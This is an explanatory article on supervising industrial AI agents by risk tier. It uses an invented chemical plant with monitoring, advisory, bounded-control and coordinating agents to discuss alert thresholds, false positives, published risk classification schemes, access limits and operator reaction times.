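# Supervising industrial AI agents by risk tier, with engineering review of alert thresholds and false-positive rates

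## Industrial AI agents, alarms and the control room

An industrial AI agent is software that uses artificial intelligence to interpret plant data and then alerts people, advises them, or acts on a physical process itself. Factories, refineries, power stations and pipelines use these agents for jobs such as spotting worn bearings and adjusting the steam flow to a distillation column. The agents work alongside human operators and the older automation that has run most plants for decades. The operators follow the process on screens in a control room and step in when something goes wrong.

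Anyone who installs these agents has to decide how closely to supervise each one and how to keep the alerts trustworthy. An agent that can open a valve needs more supervision than one that can only send a message, because it can do far more damage. Operators tend to stop reacting to alerts if too many are wrong. But if they get no alerts at all, they cannot tell whether the plant is healthy or the detector has stopped working.

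### One pump, from sensor to maintenance order

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and invoices. One pump, which pushes cooling water through a fictional chemical plant, can show how these parts fit together. Later examples use the same plant.

Sensors on a pump measure the flow of water and the vibration of the bearings. A small industrial computer nearby, called a programmable logic controller (PLC), reads the flow many times a second, compares it with the value the operator has set, and speeds up or slows down the motor to close the gap. The readings also go to the control room, where a distributed control system (DCS) collects signals from the whole plant and displays them on the operator's screen. A database called the historian stores them for months or years.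 When the vibration record suggests that a bearing is wearing out, someone opens a work order in the maintenance system and books a technician, a spare bearing and an hour when the plant can do without the pump.

Engineers often sort these parts with the Purdue Model, which runs from level 0 (the devices that touch the process) to level 5 (the company's business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. Nine government bodies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the document.

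| Purdue level | In the case of the pump | Examples of AI from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Flow and vibration sensors, motor | Mainly a source of data, for training predictive models or identifying large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that holds the flow steady | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The DCS and the operator's screen | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
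| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, spare parts, budgets | AI agents and language models that improve business processes; analysis of plant and office data together |

Most AI systems at levels 0 to 3 are predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast or classify new ones. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to written prompts, typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA also recommends that the OT network push data outward, so that the AI system has no standing access to the network. The model that assesses the pump's bearings can then read a copy of the vibration data but cannot control the motor.

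### Agents, fixed automation and the safety system

The PLC on the pump follows a rule that an engineer wrote, and another engineer can read the rule and work out what the controller will do. This makes it different from an AI agent, whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model that learned from data. Learning from data lets the agent detect patterns that nobody wrote down, such as a faint combination of vibration, heat and motor current, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

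Definitions of an AI agent differ in how much independence they require. CISA describes AI agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts autonomous actions. For the systems they review in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) also require a foundation model (a large model, such as an LLM, that its users can adapt to many tasks) at the centre of the decision-making. A vibration model that only raises alerts would not meet that requirement. It is still an industrial AI agent in the wider sense, because people in the plant act on its alerts and suffer when it is wrong.

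Plants with serious hazards usually also have a safety instrumented system. LMU (2026), in its notes on the US government's guide to OT security, sums up the purpose of these systems as emergency shutdown. A typical one has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. If the temperature in a reactor passes a hard limit, the safety system cuts off the feed, whatever command the controller, the operator or an AI agent has just given. The separation matters because a fault in the control system may have caused the danger, and the same fault must not be able to disable the protection.

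The safety system should be able to override an AI agent, and the agent should never be part of that system. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a manufacturing architecture in which an agent's commands to physical equipment remain subject to the existing control logic and to safety interlocks, which automatically block unsafe actions such as starting a pump against a closed valve. CISA says that language models in particular "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

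Agents need supervision even when the plant has a safety system. The system covers only the hazards engineers designed it for, and it protects the plant by stopping equipment, which reduces production. An agent can waste steam, spoil a batch or wear out a pump without approaching a shutdown limit.

Operators can also correct problems in the period between normal running and shutdown. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how they read alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and process trends, then decide how to bring the plant to a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown. The tutorial explores whether an LLM could propose the recovery steps, with a separate program checking each proposal before it is carried out. Vyas and colleagues write that, for now, recovery still depends heavily on the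 operators, and so on the quality of the information on their screens.

### Alerts, alarms and thresholds

An alert is any notification that an agent sends to a person. *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) defines an alarm more narrowly, as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. For example, a message that the cooling pump is due for fresh oil next month is only an alert, but a message that the flow of cooling water has collapsed while the reactor is hot is also an alarm.

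Many control systems do not make this distinction clearly. Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the US standards committee on alarm management, recommend a review called rationalization, in which engineers check every notification against the definition and remove those that do not meet it. For a made-up chemical company with about 4,500 alarms at each site, they budget for adding or removing half of them.

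The automation company Emerson claims that its operations management software cut control system alarms by over 95% at the Petromidia refinery, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026). A reduction of that size makes sense only if most of the earlier alarms called for no action, but an alarm count cannot show whether a few useful alarms were also lost.

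Most alerts have a threshold, the value above which the system notifies someone. For the invented pump, it might be a vibration of 7 millimetres per second. An AI model usually produces a score instead, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how unusual the pump's behaviour looks, and the engineers choose the score at which an alert goes out. Models that learn normal behaviour still need someone to set a threshold for how far from normal is far enough to disturb a person, though they may well be an improvement on fixed alarm limits, as vendors sometimes claim. In September 2026, for example, the software company ControlRooms announced agents that learn normal behaviour across thousands of process variables and, it claims, find anomalies before conventional alarms go off, as reported in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

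Wherever the threshold lies, each check of the pump ends in one of four ways:

| | The bearing is failing | The bearing is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent raises an alert** | True alert: a technician can replace the bearing in time | False alert: a technician inspects a sound pump |
| **The agent raises no alert** | Missed fault: the pump breaks down without warning | Correct silence: nobody does anything, rightly |

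A false alert is called a false positive, and a missed fault a false negative. An alert that arrives two minutes before a bearing seizes is effectively a missed fault too, because nobody can fetch a spare in that time. CISA advises operators to know what false positives and false negatives to expect from an AI system, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real faults. This comparison matters a great deal when faults are rare, for reasons explained later.

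Unlike a false alert, a nuisance alert is accurate, but it needs no action. Suppose the bearing is worn, its replacement is booked for Thursday, and the agent sends the same warning every hour until then. Every warning after the first is useless. These warnings would still count as true alerts in the table above, so a plant that tracked only false alerts could have an excellent record even if repeated warnings were exasperating its control room operators.

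Whether an alert counts as a false positive sometimes depends on its wording. Many pumps vibrate for a few seconds when they start. An alert that reads "high vibration" during those seconds is accurate but a nuisance, while one that reads "bearing fault" is false.

Plant staff often use "nuisance alarm" for both false alerts and nuisance alerts, which is unhelpful because the remedies are different. Fixing a false alert requires work on the sensor, the model or the threshold. Fixing a nuisance alert requires changing when the system issues alerts, such as suppressing repeats once someone has booked the repair. Cockpit rules from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), make a similar distinction. Designers must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, and must also give the crew a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert caused by a failure of the alerting function itself.

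### What industrial agents do now

Henkel and colleagues give the best overview of the newer, foundation-model agents. They screened 2,341 publications and kept the 88 that described a concrete system. A system could have several purposes, and they recorded 230 in total. Helping users was the most common, with 71, compared with 37 for process optimisation, 36 for monitoring and 23 for direct control. Three quarters of the systems were between laboratory validation and demonstration, and only eight (9.1%) were at or near operational use.

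These figures probably understate what is running today. The search dates from September 2025, and companies have little reason to write papers about software that already works for them. The review also leaves out older predictive models that aren't built around a foundation model, although industrial engineers have used machine learning for many years. Still, Ren and colleagues similarly judged in October 2026 that industrial applications of LLM-driven agents remain at an early stage, often follow predefined workflows, and are limited in core tasks such as process control.

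The Oxeno business of the German chemicals company Evonik uses an advisory system called COMPAS daily in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Among other things, it helps separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. Plants of this kind often run with a generous safety margin on product quality, which uses extra steam. The developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model of the process and trained AI models on the results, so a calculation that used to take hours now takes seconds. The software shows its recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Evonik, reporting on its own technology, says the first applications used about 6% less steam per unit of product and reduced CO₂ by over 8.8%.

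Agents that act on their own in the control room are newer, and so far the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies that sell them. In June 2026 Honeywell presented a platform whose agents, it says, detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them, with a live demonstration at a Borouge petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) is a little inconsistent about how mature the project is. It quotes Honeywell's head of process automation on bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but it also calls the project a proof of concept and says Borouge plans further work to demonstrate the technology's potential. Proof of concept seems the safer description. Even so, the project puts agents at level 2 of the Purdue Model, well below the business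 networks where CISA's examples had placed them six months earlier.

A buyer learns more from asking what the software can read, what it can change, and who has to approve the change than from the word "agent" on a product. Li Peigen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a manufacturing forum in October 2026 that sellers were repackaging traditional automation tools as AI agent platforms, and that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses, according to a news report by 宋 (2026), *工程院院士李培根：高风险场景中人机分工须更精细，而非更激进*.

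### An invented plant with four agents

The invented chemical plant with the cooling pump has four agents, and those questions have a different answer for each of them.

The monitoring agent reads vibration data from the pumps and raises an alert when a bearing seems to be wearing out. It cannot change anything. If it fails, the result is unnecessary inspections or an unexpected breakdown.

The **advisory agent** recommends settings for a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Like Evonik's software, it might suggest using slightly less steam for the same purity. An operator has to approve each recommendation before it takes effect, so a bad one does harm only if the operator approves it.

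The **bounded-control agent** adjusts the flow of cooling water minute by minute, between a minimum and a maximum that engineers have fixed. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, but the operator can see them and take over. The reactor's safety instrumented system remains entirely separate.

The **coordinating agent** directs several production lines. When one line slows down, it can shift work to another, change the order of batches and send new targets to the cooling agent without approval for each step. It never operates valves directly, but if it misjudges the state of one line, it can send wrong instructions to all the others. Each of those instructions may look reasonable to the operator of the line that receives it.

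## How an agent is assigned to a risk tier

A risk tier is a class of agents that receive the same supervision because their authority and the consequences of their failure are similar. To choose the tier, engineers need to find out what the agent can change, what the worst credible consequence of a failure is, whether anyone can check its output before harm follows, whether its actions are reversible, and whether an independent safeguard would still work. They don't use the agent's accuracy to choose the tier because even a very accurate agent will sometimes be wrong, and the tier depends mainly on the consequences of those errors.

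There is no generally accepted set of tiers for industrial agents, so plants have to build their own. Several published schemes can help, but most cover only part of the risk.

### What engineers need to know about an agent

An agent's access determines what it can change, and that access may be wider than its job requires. If the advisory agent in the invented plant logs in with an engineer's account that can write settings, it can change the steam flow, even though its developers intended it only to make suggestions. Engineers should list every system the agent can write to and every other agent that acts on its messages.

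The worst credible consequence is the worst thing that could plausibly happen if the agent gave a wrong output, or none at all, at a bad moment. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Probability is hard to estimate for a new agent because nobody has watched it for long enough, so it makes sense to start with severity. Engineers should judge severity as if the plant had no safety system. Otherwise they may count the same protection twice, once here and once when they consider safeguards.

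An operator checking an agent's output needs time and information that does not come from the agent. If a wrong cooling setting can overheat a reactor in two minutes, an operator who needs ten minutes to recognise the mistake cannot prevent the damage. Checks can also fail when there is plenty of time. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) points out that a person who accepts every recommendation is not serving as a backstop.

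An operator can usually reverse a change to a setting in seconds, but that may not undo the effects of the change. If a distillation column gets too little steam for ten minutes, the operator can restore the steam and distil the impure product again, but ten minutes of too little cooling in a reactor may ruin the batch for good.

Finally, an independent safeguard must not depend on anything that could fail together with the agent, including shared sensors, which are easy to overlook. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes an AI system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. The system forecasts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown stops the refuelling if the hydrogen reaches its flammable limit. The AI system cannot disable the shutdown, but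 both use the same sensor inputs, so a faulty sensor could give the operators a wrong forecast and the shutdown system a wrong reading at the same time.

### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US have combined some of these considerations in a simple chart. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) crosses the significance of a failure with the amount of autonomy the AI has:

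| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with human supervision or little intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no impact on safety or security** | Region 1: developers may have more flexibility | Region 2: people may have less time to correct a fault |
| **Failure could have a significant impact on safety or security** | Region 3: for example, AI that helps design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: for example, control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised |

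Regions three and four differ in how much time there is to verify the output. In region three, someone can verify it before anyone acts on it, while in region four a person might be able to verify it in principle, but not within a reasonable time. If an AI system proposes a new test schedule for shutdown valves, engineers can spend a week checking the proposal while the old schedule continues. They can't check each change this way if the system adjusts a reactor's controls every second.

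Adding a human approver moves an agent from region four to region three only if the approver has enough time to find a mistake. Without that time, the plant depends on the AI working properly, or on more robust equipment that limits the damage when it doesn't.

The regulators warn that an unnoticed error in region three could still significantly affect safety, and they call for a robust verification process. They also warn about common-cause failure, where the same AI system makes the same mistake at several sites.

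The chart is a good starting point for other industries because it treats consequence and autonomy separately. But it leaves out reversibility and has only two levels of consequence, both about safety and security, so a plant that also wants to protect production has to add production losses itself. The regulators describe the chart as one way to consider risk and do not claim that it can quantify risk, and their paper does not set requirements. The NRC, the US regulator, separately reviewed its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification.

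### What the other schemes measure

The chart's autonomy axis uses four terms from the NRC's AI Strategic Plan of 2023: insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. At the insight and collaboration levels, AI assists or augments human decisions. At the operation level, AI makes decisions under human supervision, and at full autonomy people intervene little or not at all. These levels describe who makes a decision but not how serious its consequences could be, so an agent that controls car park lights could be at the same level as one that controls reactor cooling.

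*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role instead. The user may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. An operator directs the work with the agent's help, while an observer can only watch the agent and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, so a plant can ask a vendor for less autonomy without accepting a weaker model.

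But the five roles do not measure how much an agent can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator. If it runs all day without supervision, it has high autonomy but can do very little. The invented vibration agent is also highly autonomous on their measure, because it runs without anyone's involvement, yet it is at the NRC's lowest level because people make all the decisions.

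TR 5469 classifies AI by its relationship to a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. The Bureau of Indian Standards, which adopted the report's text unchanged in 2024, reproduces these usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Part of the safety-related system while it runs. At A1 the AI can make automated decisions; at A2 it cannot, as in some diagnostic tools |
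| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety-related system, with the same distinction between 1 and 2 |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently isolated to have no effect on it |

The report combines these levels with three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. At level D, however, engineers can use existing approaches to risk reduction for any class. This gives designers a strong incentive to claim level D.

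Flehmig and colleagues claim it for their hydrogen forecaster, on the grounds that the emergency shutdown is independent. The claim is debatable, because the forecaster is meant to help operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary, which would make shutdowns less frequent. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand on a safety system, so the forecaster looks more like level C.

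TR 5469 is useful for finding these indirect effects, but it covers only safety functions, so an agent at level D could still spoil every batch in the plant. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further, and the German standards body DIN describes its first part as a set of requirements. TS 22440 seems to be unfinished. ISO/IEC closed the vote on a committee draft of the third part in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues described the standard as under development in October.

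*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents the broadest of the schemes. ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, authority to act, control over other agents and "blast radius" (the scale of potential harm). A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. In one example, agents in physical equipment average 1.92, which would otherwise put them in the middle tier, but they go into the highest because they score 3 on autonomy, authority to act, blast radius and reversibility.

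A plant should copy this rule, because a good score on data protection does not make an agent that could overheat a reactor any safer. The dimensions fit industry less well. Several concern data exposure, and none covers how much time there is to verify an output or whether there is an independent safeguard. An agent that monitors pump vibration and keeps years of history could score 3 for long-term memory and be placed in the same tier as a surgical robot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently, and that ARC currently works best for financial services and healthcare.

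### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on the providers and users of high-risk AI systems. An industrial agent's classification depends mainly on whether it is a safety component. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the definition and the dates in July 2026.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, an AI system now serves a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A system used solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component. But a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, so a vendor cannot avoid that classification just by calling its product an optimiser.

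A safety component can be high-risk because of where a company uses it or because of the product it belongs to:

- **Critical infrastructure**, such as the supply of electricity, gas or water. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists critical infrastructure among the uses with this date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later.
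- **Products under certain EU safety laws**, such as pressure equipment, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The obligations apply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead obliges the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules.

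The legal category cannot replace a risk tier. It only separates high-risk systems from all others, which is too coarse for deciding who should watch a system and how closely. An agent outside the category may also be able to do a lot of commercial damage.

### Classifying the four invented agents

The invented plant uses four tiers. An agent's authority sets its lowest possible tier: tier 1 for a monitoring agent, tier 2 for an advisory agent, tier 3 for a bounded-control agent and tier 4 for a coordinating agent. The other answers can raise the tier but not lower it, however good the plant's safety system is.

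The plant also refuses to install an agent if its failure could seriously hurt someone, nobody could check its output in time, and no independent safeguard would work. Closer supervision would not solve the problem in these cases. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly say that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify.

The monitoring agent stays in tier 1. It receives a copy of the vibration data and can only send alerts, so it takes no action that anyone would need to reverse. The reactor's safety system does not depend on it. If the agent misses a worn bearing, the cooling pump may break down, but a standby pump starts automatically. A technician can check any alert by inspecting the pump, and also measures the vibration of every pump on a weekly round.

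The advisory agent suggests steam settings for the distillation column. The worst credible result of a bad suggestion is a few hours of impure product, which the plant can distil again. The operator has about twenty minutes to compare each suggestion with the column's temperatures and the latest purity measurement. The column's pressure protection works without the agent. The agent belongs in tier 2, provided that the operator actually makes the comparison.

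The bounded-control agent can set the cooling flow anywhere between its minimum and maximum. In the worst case, it sets the flow to the minimum just as the reactor is producing the most heat. The temperature could become dangerous within two minutes, so nobody can check each adjustment first. The operator could restore the flow but might still lose the batch. The safety system has its own temperature sensor and would cut off the feed, so the agent stays in tier 3. If the two shared a sensor, the engineers would have to install a second one before using the agent.

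The coordinating agent, which can change targets and the order of batches on several lines, belongs in tier 4. If it wrongly concluded that one line was idle and started heat-producing batches on all the others at once, the batches would together need more cooling water than the plant has. The operators each see only their own line, so they are unlikely to notice in time, and nobody can undo a chemical reaction once it has started. The safety systems would still work, but they might have to stop several reactors at the same time.

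Under ARC, a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it, which would put the cooling agent in that tier too. In the invented plant, the cooling agent stays in tier 3 because its limits are the same whether a target comes from an operator or another agent. The combined system still gets tier 4 supervision.

The published schemes would sort the same agents quite differently. These are judgements, and another engineer might disagree with some of them:

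| Agent | Plant's tier | Regulators' region | NRC level | TR 5469 usage level | User's role in Feng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | Insight | C or D | Observer |
| Advisory | 2 | 1 | Collaboration | C or D | Operator |
| Bounded-control | 3 | 4 | Operation | C | No good match |
| Coordinating | 4 | 4 | Operation | C | Approver or observer |

Feng calls the person who approves the advisory agent's suggestions an "operator". An "approver" supervises a much more independent agent, which asks for help only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The cooling agent doesn't match any of Feng's roles well. It acts without approval, like a highly autonomous agent, but the person supervising it can take over at any moment, like a close collaborator.

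Under EU law, the advisory agent is probably not a safety component, since it only optimises steam use. The cooling agent is more likely to qualify because its failure could endanger people, but it would also have to belong to a product or use that the law covers.

### Can an agent that cannot act be dangerous?

An agent that can only read data does not always belong in the lowest tier. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from the turbine side of a nuclear power station and identifies maintenance that the station could reduce. The system controls nothing, but if the station follows its advice and maintenance suffers, the turbine may trip (shut down automatically) more often without good reason. Those trips can then cause the reactor to trip, which puts extra demand on the reactor's safety systems.

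The frequency of a dangerous failure is roughly the number of times per year that the plant needs its safety system, multiplied by the probability that the system fails when needed. For example, if a safety system fails once in every 1,000 demands and the plant needs it once every two years, a dangerous failure happens about once in 2,000 years on average. If poor maintenance advice raises the demand to twice a year, a dangerous failure happens about once in 500 years, which is four times as often, even with no change to the safety system.

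The regulators discuss this example under regions one and two, where failure has little or no direct impact on safety, so an engineer who reads their chart quickly could miss the risk. TR 5469 handles the case better, because level C explicitly includes AI that changes the demand on a safety system. Time to verify is of limited help here, even if engineers have months to study the advice, because each reduction in maintenance may look reasonable on its own and the extra trips may not appear until much later.

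A monitoring agent can also become more dangerous when people rely on it and stop doing their own checks. Suppose the invented plant is pleased with its vibration agent and cancels the technician's weekly rounds. The software is the same and still cannot change anything, but when it misses a worn bearing, nobody else is checking for one.

Suppose the agent detects 90% of bearing faults in time and the weekly rounds detect 80%. Out of 100 faults, the agent misses 10. If the two methods miss faults independently, the technician finds 8 of those 10 and 2 go unnoticed. Without the rounds, all 10 go unnoticed, five times as many. The real difference is probably smaller, because a fault that is hard for the agent to detect may also be hard for the technician. But a technician may notice leaks, smells and loose bolts that a vibration sensor cannot detect.

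The change also makes the agent's output harder to check. People can check an alert by inspecting the pump, but without an alert they have no reason to look. The IAEA cites failure to detect a critical equipment failure as an example of what could go wrong with AI for predictive maintenance. Once the rounds end, the engineers should move the vibration agent to at least tier 2. If the plant also had no standby pump, a missed fault could cut off the reactor's cooling, and tier 3 would be more appropriate.

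An agent that cannot act is low-risk only if its mistakes cannot do much harm or people have another way to catch them. Engineers should ask what work the agent will replace as well as what it can control.

### Access limits must come from outside the agent

All of these classifications assume that the agent can do only what the engineers think it can do. Instructions cannot guarantee this, because the agent might misunderstand them or someone might trick it into ignoring them. If a developer tells a language model never to change a setting but gives it an account with permission to change it, the agent's tier should reflect that permission.

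The same problem can arise in a test. Suppose engineers tell the coordinating agent that it is working on a simulated plant, but a wrong network setting connects it to the real one. Its commands would then change real production, even though everyone believed the test was harmless.

In the invented plant, the agents are limited by equipment and account permissions that they cannot change. The monitoring agent gets its data through a one-way export, in line with CISA's advice to push data out of the OT network. The advisory agent's account can read settings but not write them. The PLC rejects any cooling flow outside the permitted range, whoever requests it, and the coordinating agent has no account on the controllers that operate the valves. Before the plant assigns a tier, an engineer logs in to a test system with each agent's credentials and tries the actions that the agent should be unable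 to take.

Well-chosen limits can also reduce the worst credible consequence. If the engineers set the minimum cooling flow high enough for the reactor at its hottest, the agent controlling the flow cannot overheat the reactor by choosing the minimum. Its worst mistake would then be to waste water and cool the batch too much. But the agent can then save less water when the reactor is cooler.

An agent's access can change even if its model stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. A plant needs the same rule for its risk tiers. If a software update lets the advisory agent apply its own suggestions, the engineers have to reclassify the agent before anyone enables that feature.

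## What supervision each tier receives

After assigning an agent to a tier, engineers have to decide who watches it, what that person can see and how quickly they could stop it. In the invented plant, engineers periodically review the monitoring agent, an operator approves the advisory agent's suggestions before they take effect, and an operator supervises the bounded-control agent in real time. Production managers oversee the coordinating agent, while the operators continue to supervise their own lines.

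*Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, by Manditereza, proposes a very similar arrangement. Manditereza works for HiveMQ, which sells software for moving industrial data, so this is a vendor's proposal with no official standing. It is still useful because it connects each level of authority to a job that already exists in most plants.

| Agent | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor decides | What the supervisor can stop | How soon |
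|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (tier 1) | Records of alerts, inspections and breakdowns | Whether the agent and its threshold are still good enough | The agent's alerts | At the next review, or within a day if an automatic check fails |
| Advisory (tier 2) | Each suggestion, the reasons for it and independent measurements | Whether to accept, change or reject the suggestion | Any suggestion | Before anything changes |
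| Bounded-control (tier 3) | The agent's adjustments, the process and the limits, live | Whether the agent should stay in control | The agent's control of the cooling water | Within seconds of the decision |
| Coordinating (tier 4) | All the lines, the resources they share and the production plan | What the agent should prioritise and how much authority it keeps | All the agent's instructions | Within minutes; an operator can refuse an instruction to one line at once |

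### Engineering review for the monitoring agent

At each review, the engineer responsible for the vibration agent checks whether the alert threshold still makes sense, how many alerts were false and which faults the agent missed. The engineer does not watch the agent while it works. This supervision is enough for an agent that cannot change anything, as long as a technician still measures the pumps every week.

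The weakness of this form of supervision is that a failure can go unnoticed until the next review. Suppose the plant reviews the agent every three months, and a vibration sensor fails the day after a review. The agent receives a flat signal and sends no alerts, just as it would send none for a healthy pump. The engineer would find out almost three months later. If sensors fail at random times, the average delay is about six weeks. The technician's rounds might reveal a worn bearing in that time, but not that the agent had stopped working.

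A small program that checks daily whether each sensor is sending plausible readings would shorten the delay to a day. CISA gives a similar example of a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data. Engineers log all its inputs and outputs, display its performance on a dashboard, and use a statistical test to flag unusual predictions. Because software checks the system continuously, people can review it occasionally.

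### Approval for the advisory agent

The operator of the distillation column sees each suggestion before it takes effect. Manditereza recommends showing the current and suggested values side by side, with the expected improvement, the agent's confidence and the factors behind the suggestion. This information does not replace the comparison with the column's own measurements.

If the operator is too busy to approve a change, the column stays at the old setting, which is safe but uses a little more steam than necessary.

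CISA suggests putting recommendations from more passive AI systems through the plant's existing management of change, the formal procedure for proposing, assessing, approving and recording changes. That would suit a suggestion to service a pump less often, which engineers can study for a week, but it would be far too slow for a steam setting that is useful only for the next twenty minutes. For short-lived recommendations like that, the invented plant relies on the operator's approval and an automatic record of it.

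Approval fails when people get used to confirmation requests and begin to approve them without looking. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identified this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of agents.

An approval can also come too late. If the feed's composition changes before the operator accepts a suggestion, a setting that was right when the agent proposed it may be wrong. Suggestions in the invented plant therefore expire after twenty minutes.

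Even when approval works well, it can be a nuisance to the people doing it. Google's data centres began using AI recommendations for cooling in 2016. The operators learned some better practices from the recommendations, but reported that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work, and Google let the AI control the cooling directly. Other plants should expect the same pressure, because the approval step will seem more pointless as an advisory agent's suggestions improve.

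### Real-time supervision and the time test

Real-time supervision means a qualified operator watches the agent and can override it. Manditereza stresses that the operator should judge whether the agent's decisions suit the current situation, including conditions the agent may be unable to detect. For example, the operator may know that a maintenance crew is about to shut down a cooling water pump, while the agent has only the sensor readings.

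The operator can prevent harm only by being faster than the failure:

*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time from the agent's error to harm*

The time to act starts when the agent makes the error and includes the time the process takes to respond. A reactor, for example, takes time to cool after someone opens a valve. Engineers who count from the first alarm will overestimate how much time the operator has.

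The invented cooling agent can fail slowly or quickly. In the slow failure, the reactor's feed changes, the agent underestimates the heat, and it sets the coolant flow slightly too low. The temperature creeps up and would spoil the batch after an hour and a half. In the fast failure, which is the worst case from the tier assessment, the agent cuts the flow to the minimum when the reactor is hottest.

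| | Slow failure | Fast failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Diagnose | 10 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Act, including the reactor's response | 5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| **Total** | **25 minutes** | **2 minutes 15 seconds** |
| Time from error to harm | 90 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Can the operator prevent the harm? | Yes, with 65 minutes to spare | No |

The figures for the fast failure are optimistic, since they assume the operator is already looking at the right screen. A better alarm might save 20 seconds, and the agent would then pass the test by five seconds, but no plant should rely on that margin. Engineers should use the time a slow operator needs in difficult conditions. If they use the average, the operator may be too late about half the time.

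More supervision would not fix the fast failure either, because a second operator would also need time to notice and diagnose it. The plant has to prevent the harm with equipment. It could raise the minimum flow, which wastes water whenever the reactor is cool, or limit how quickly the agent can reduce the flow. Suppose the flow is 100 cubic metres an hour, the reactor needs 70 at its hottest, and the PLC (the local controller) lets the agent lower the flow by only 1 cubic metre an hour each minute. Cooling then stays sufficient for 30 minutes after the agent starts to reduce the flow. The limit slows the failure enough that even an operator who needs the full 25 minutes can step in.

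This limit applies only to reductions, so the agent can still increase the cooling as fast as the valve allows. But the limit does not help if the agent fails to increase the flow when a reaction begins. In that case, an interlock opens the cooling valve fully when the reactor passes a warning temperature, whatever the agent is doing. If the interlock also fails, the separate safety system cuts off the feed.

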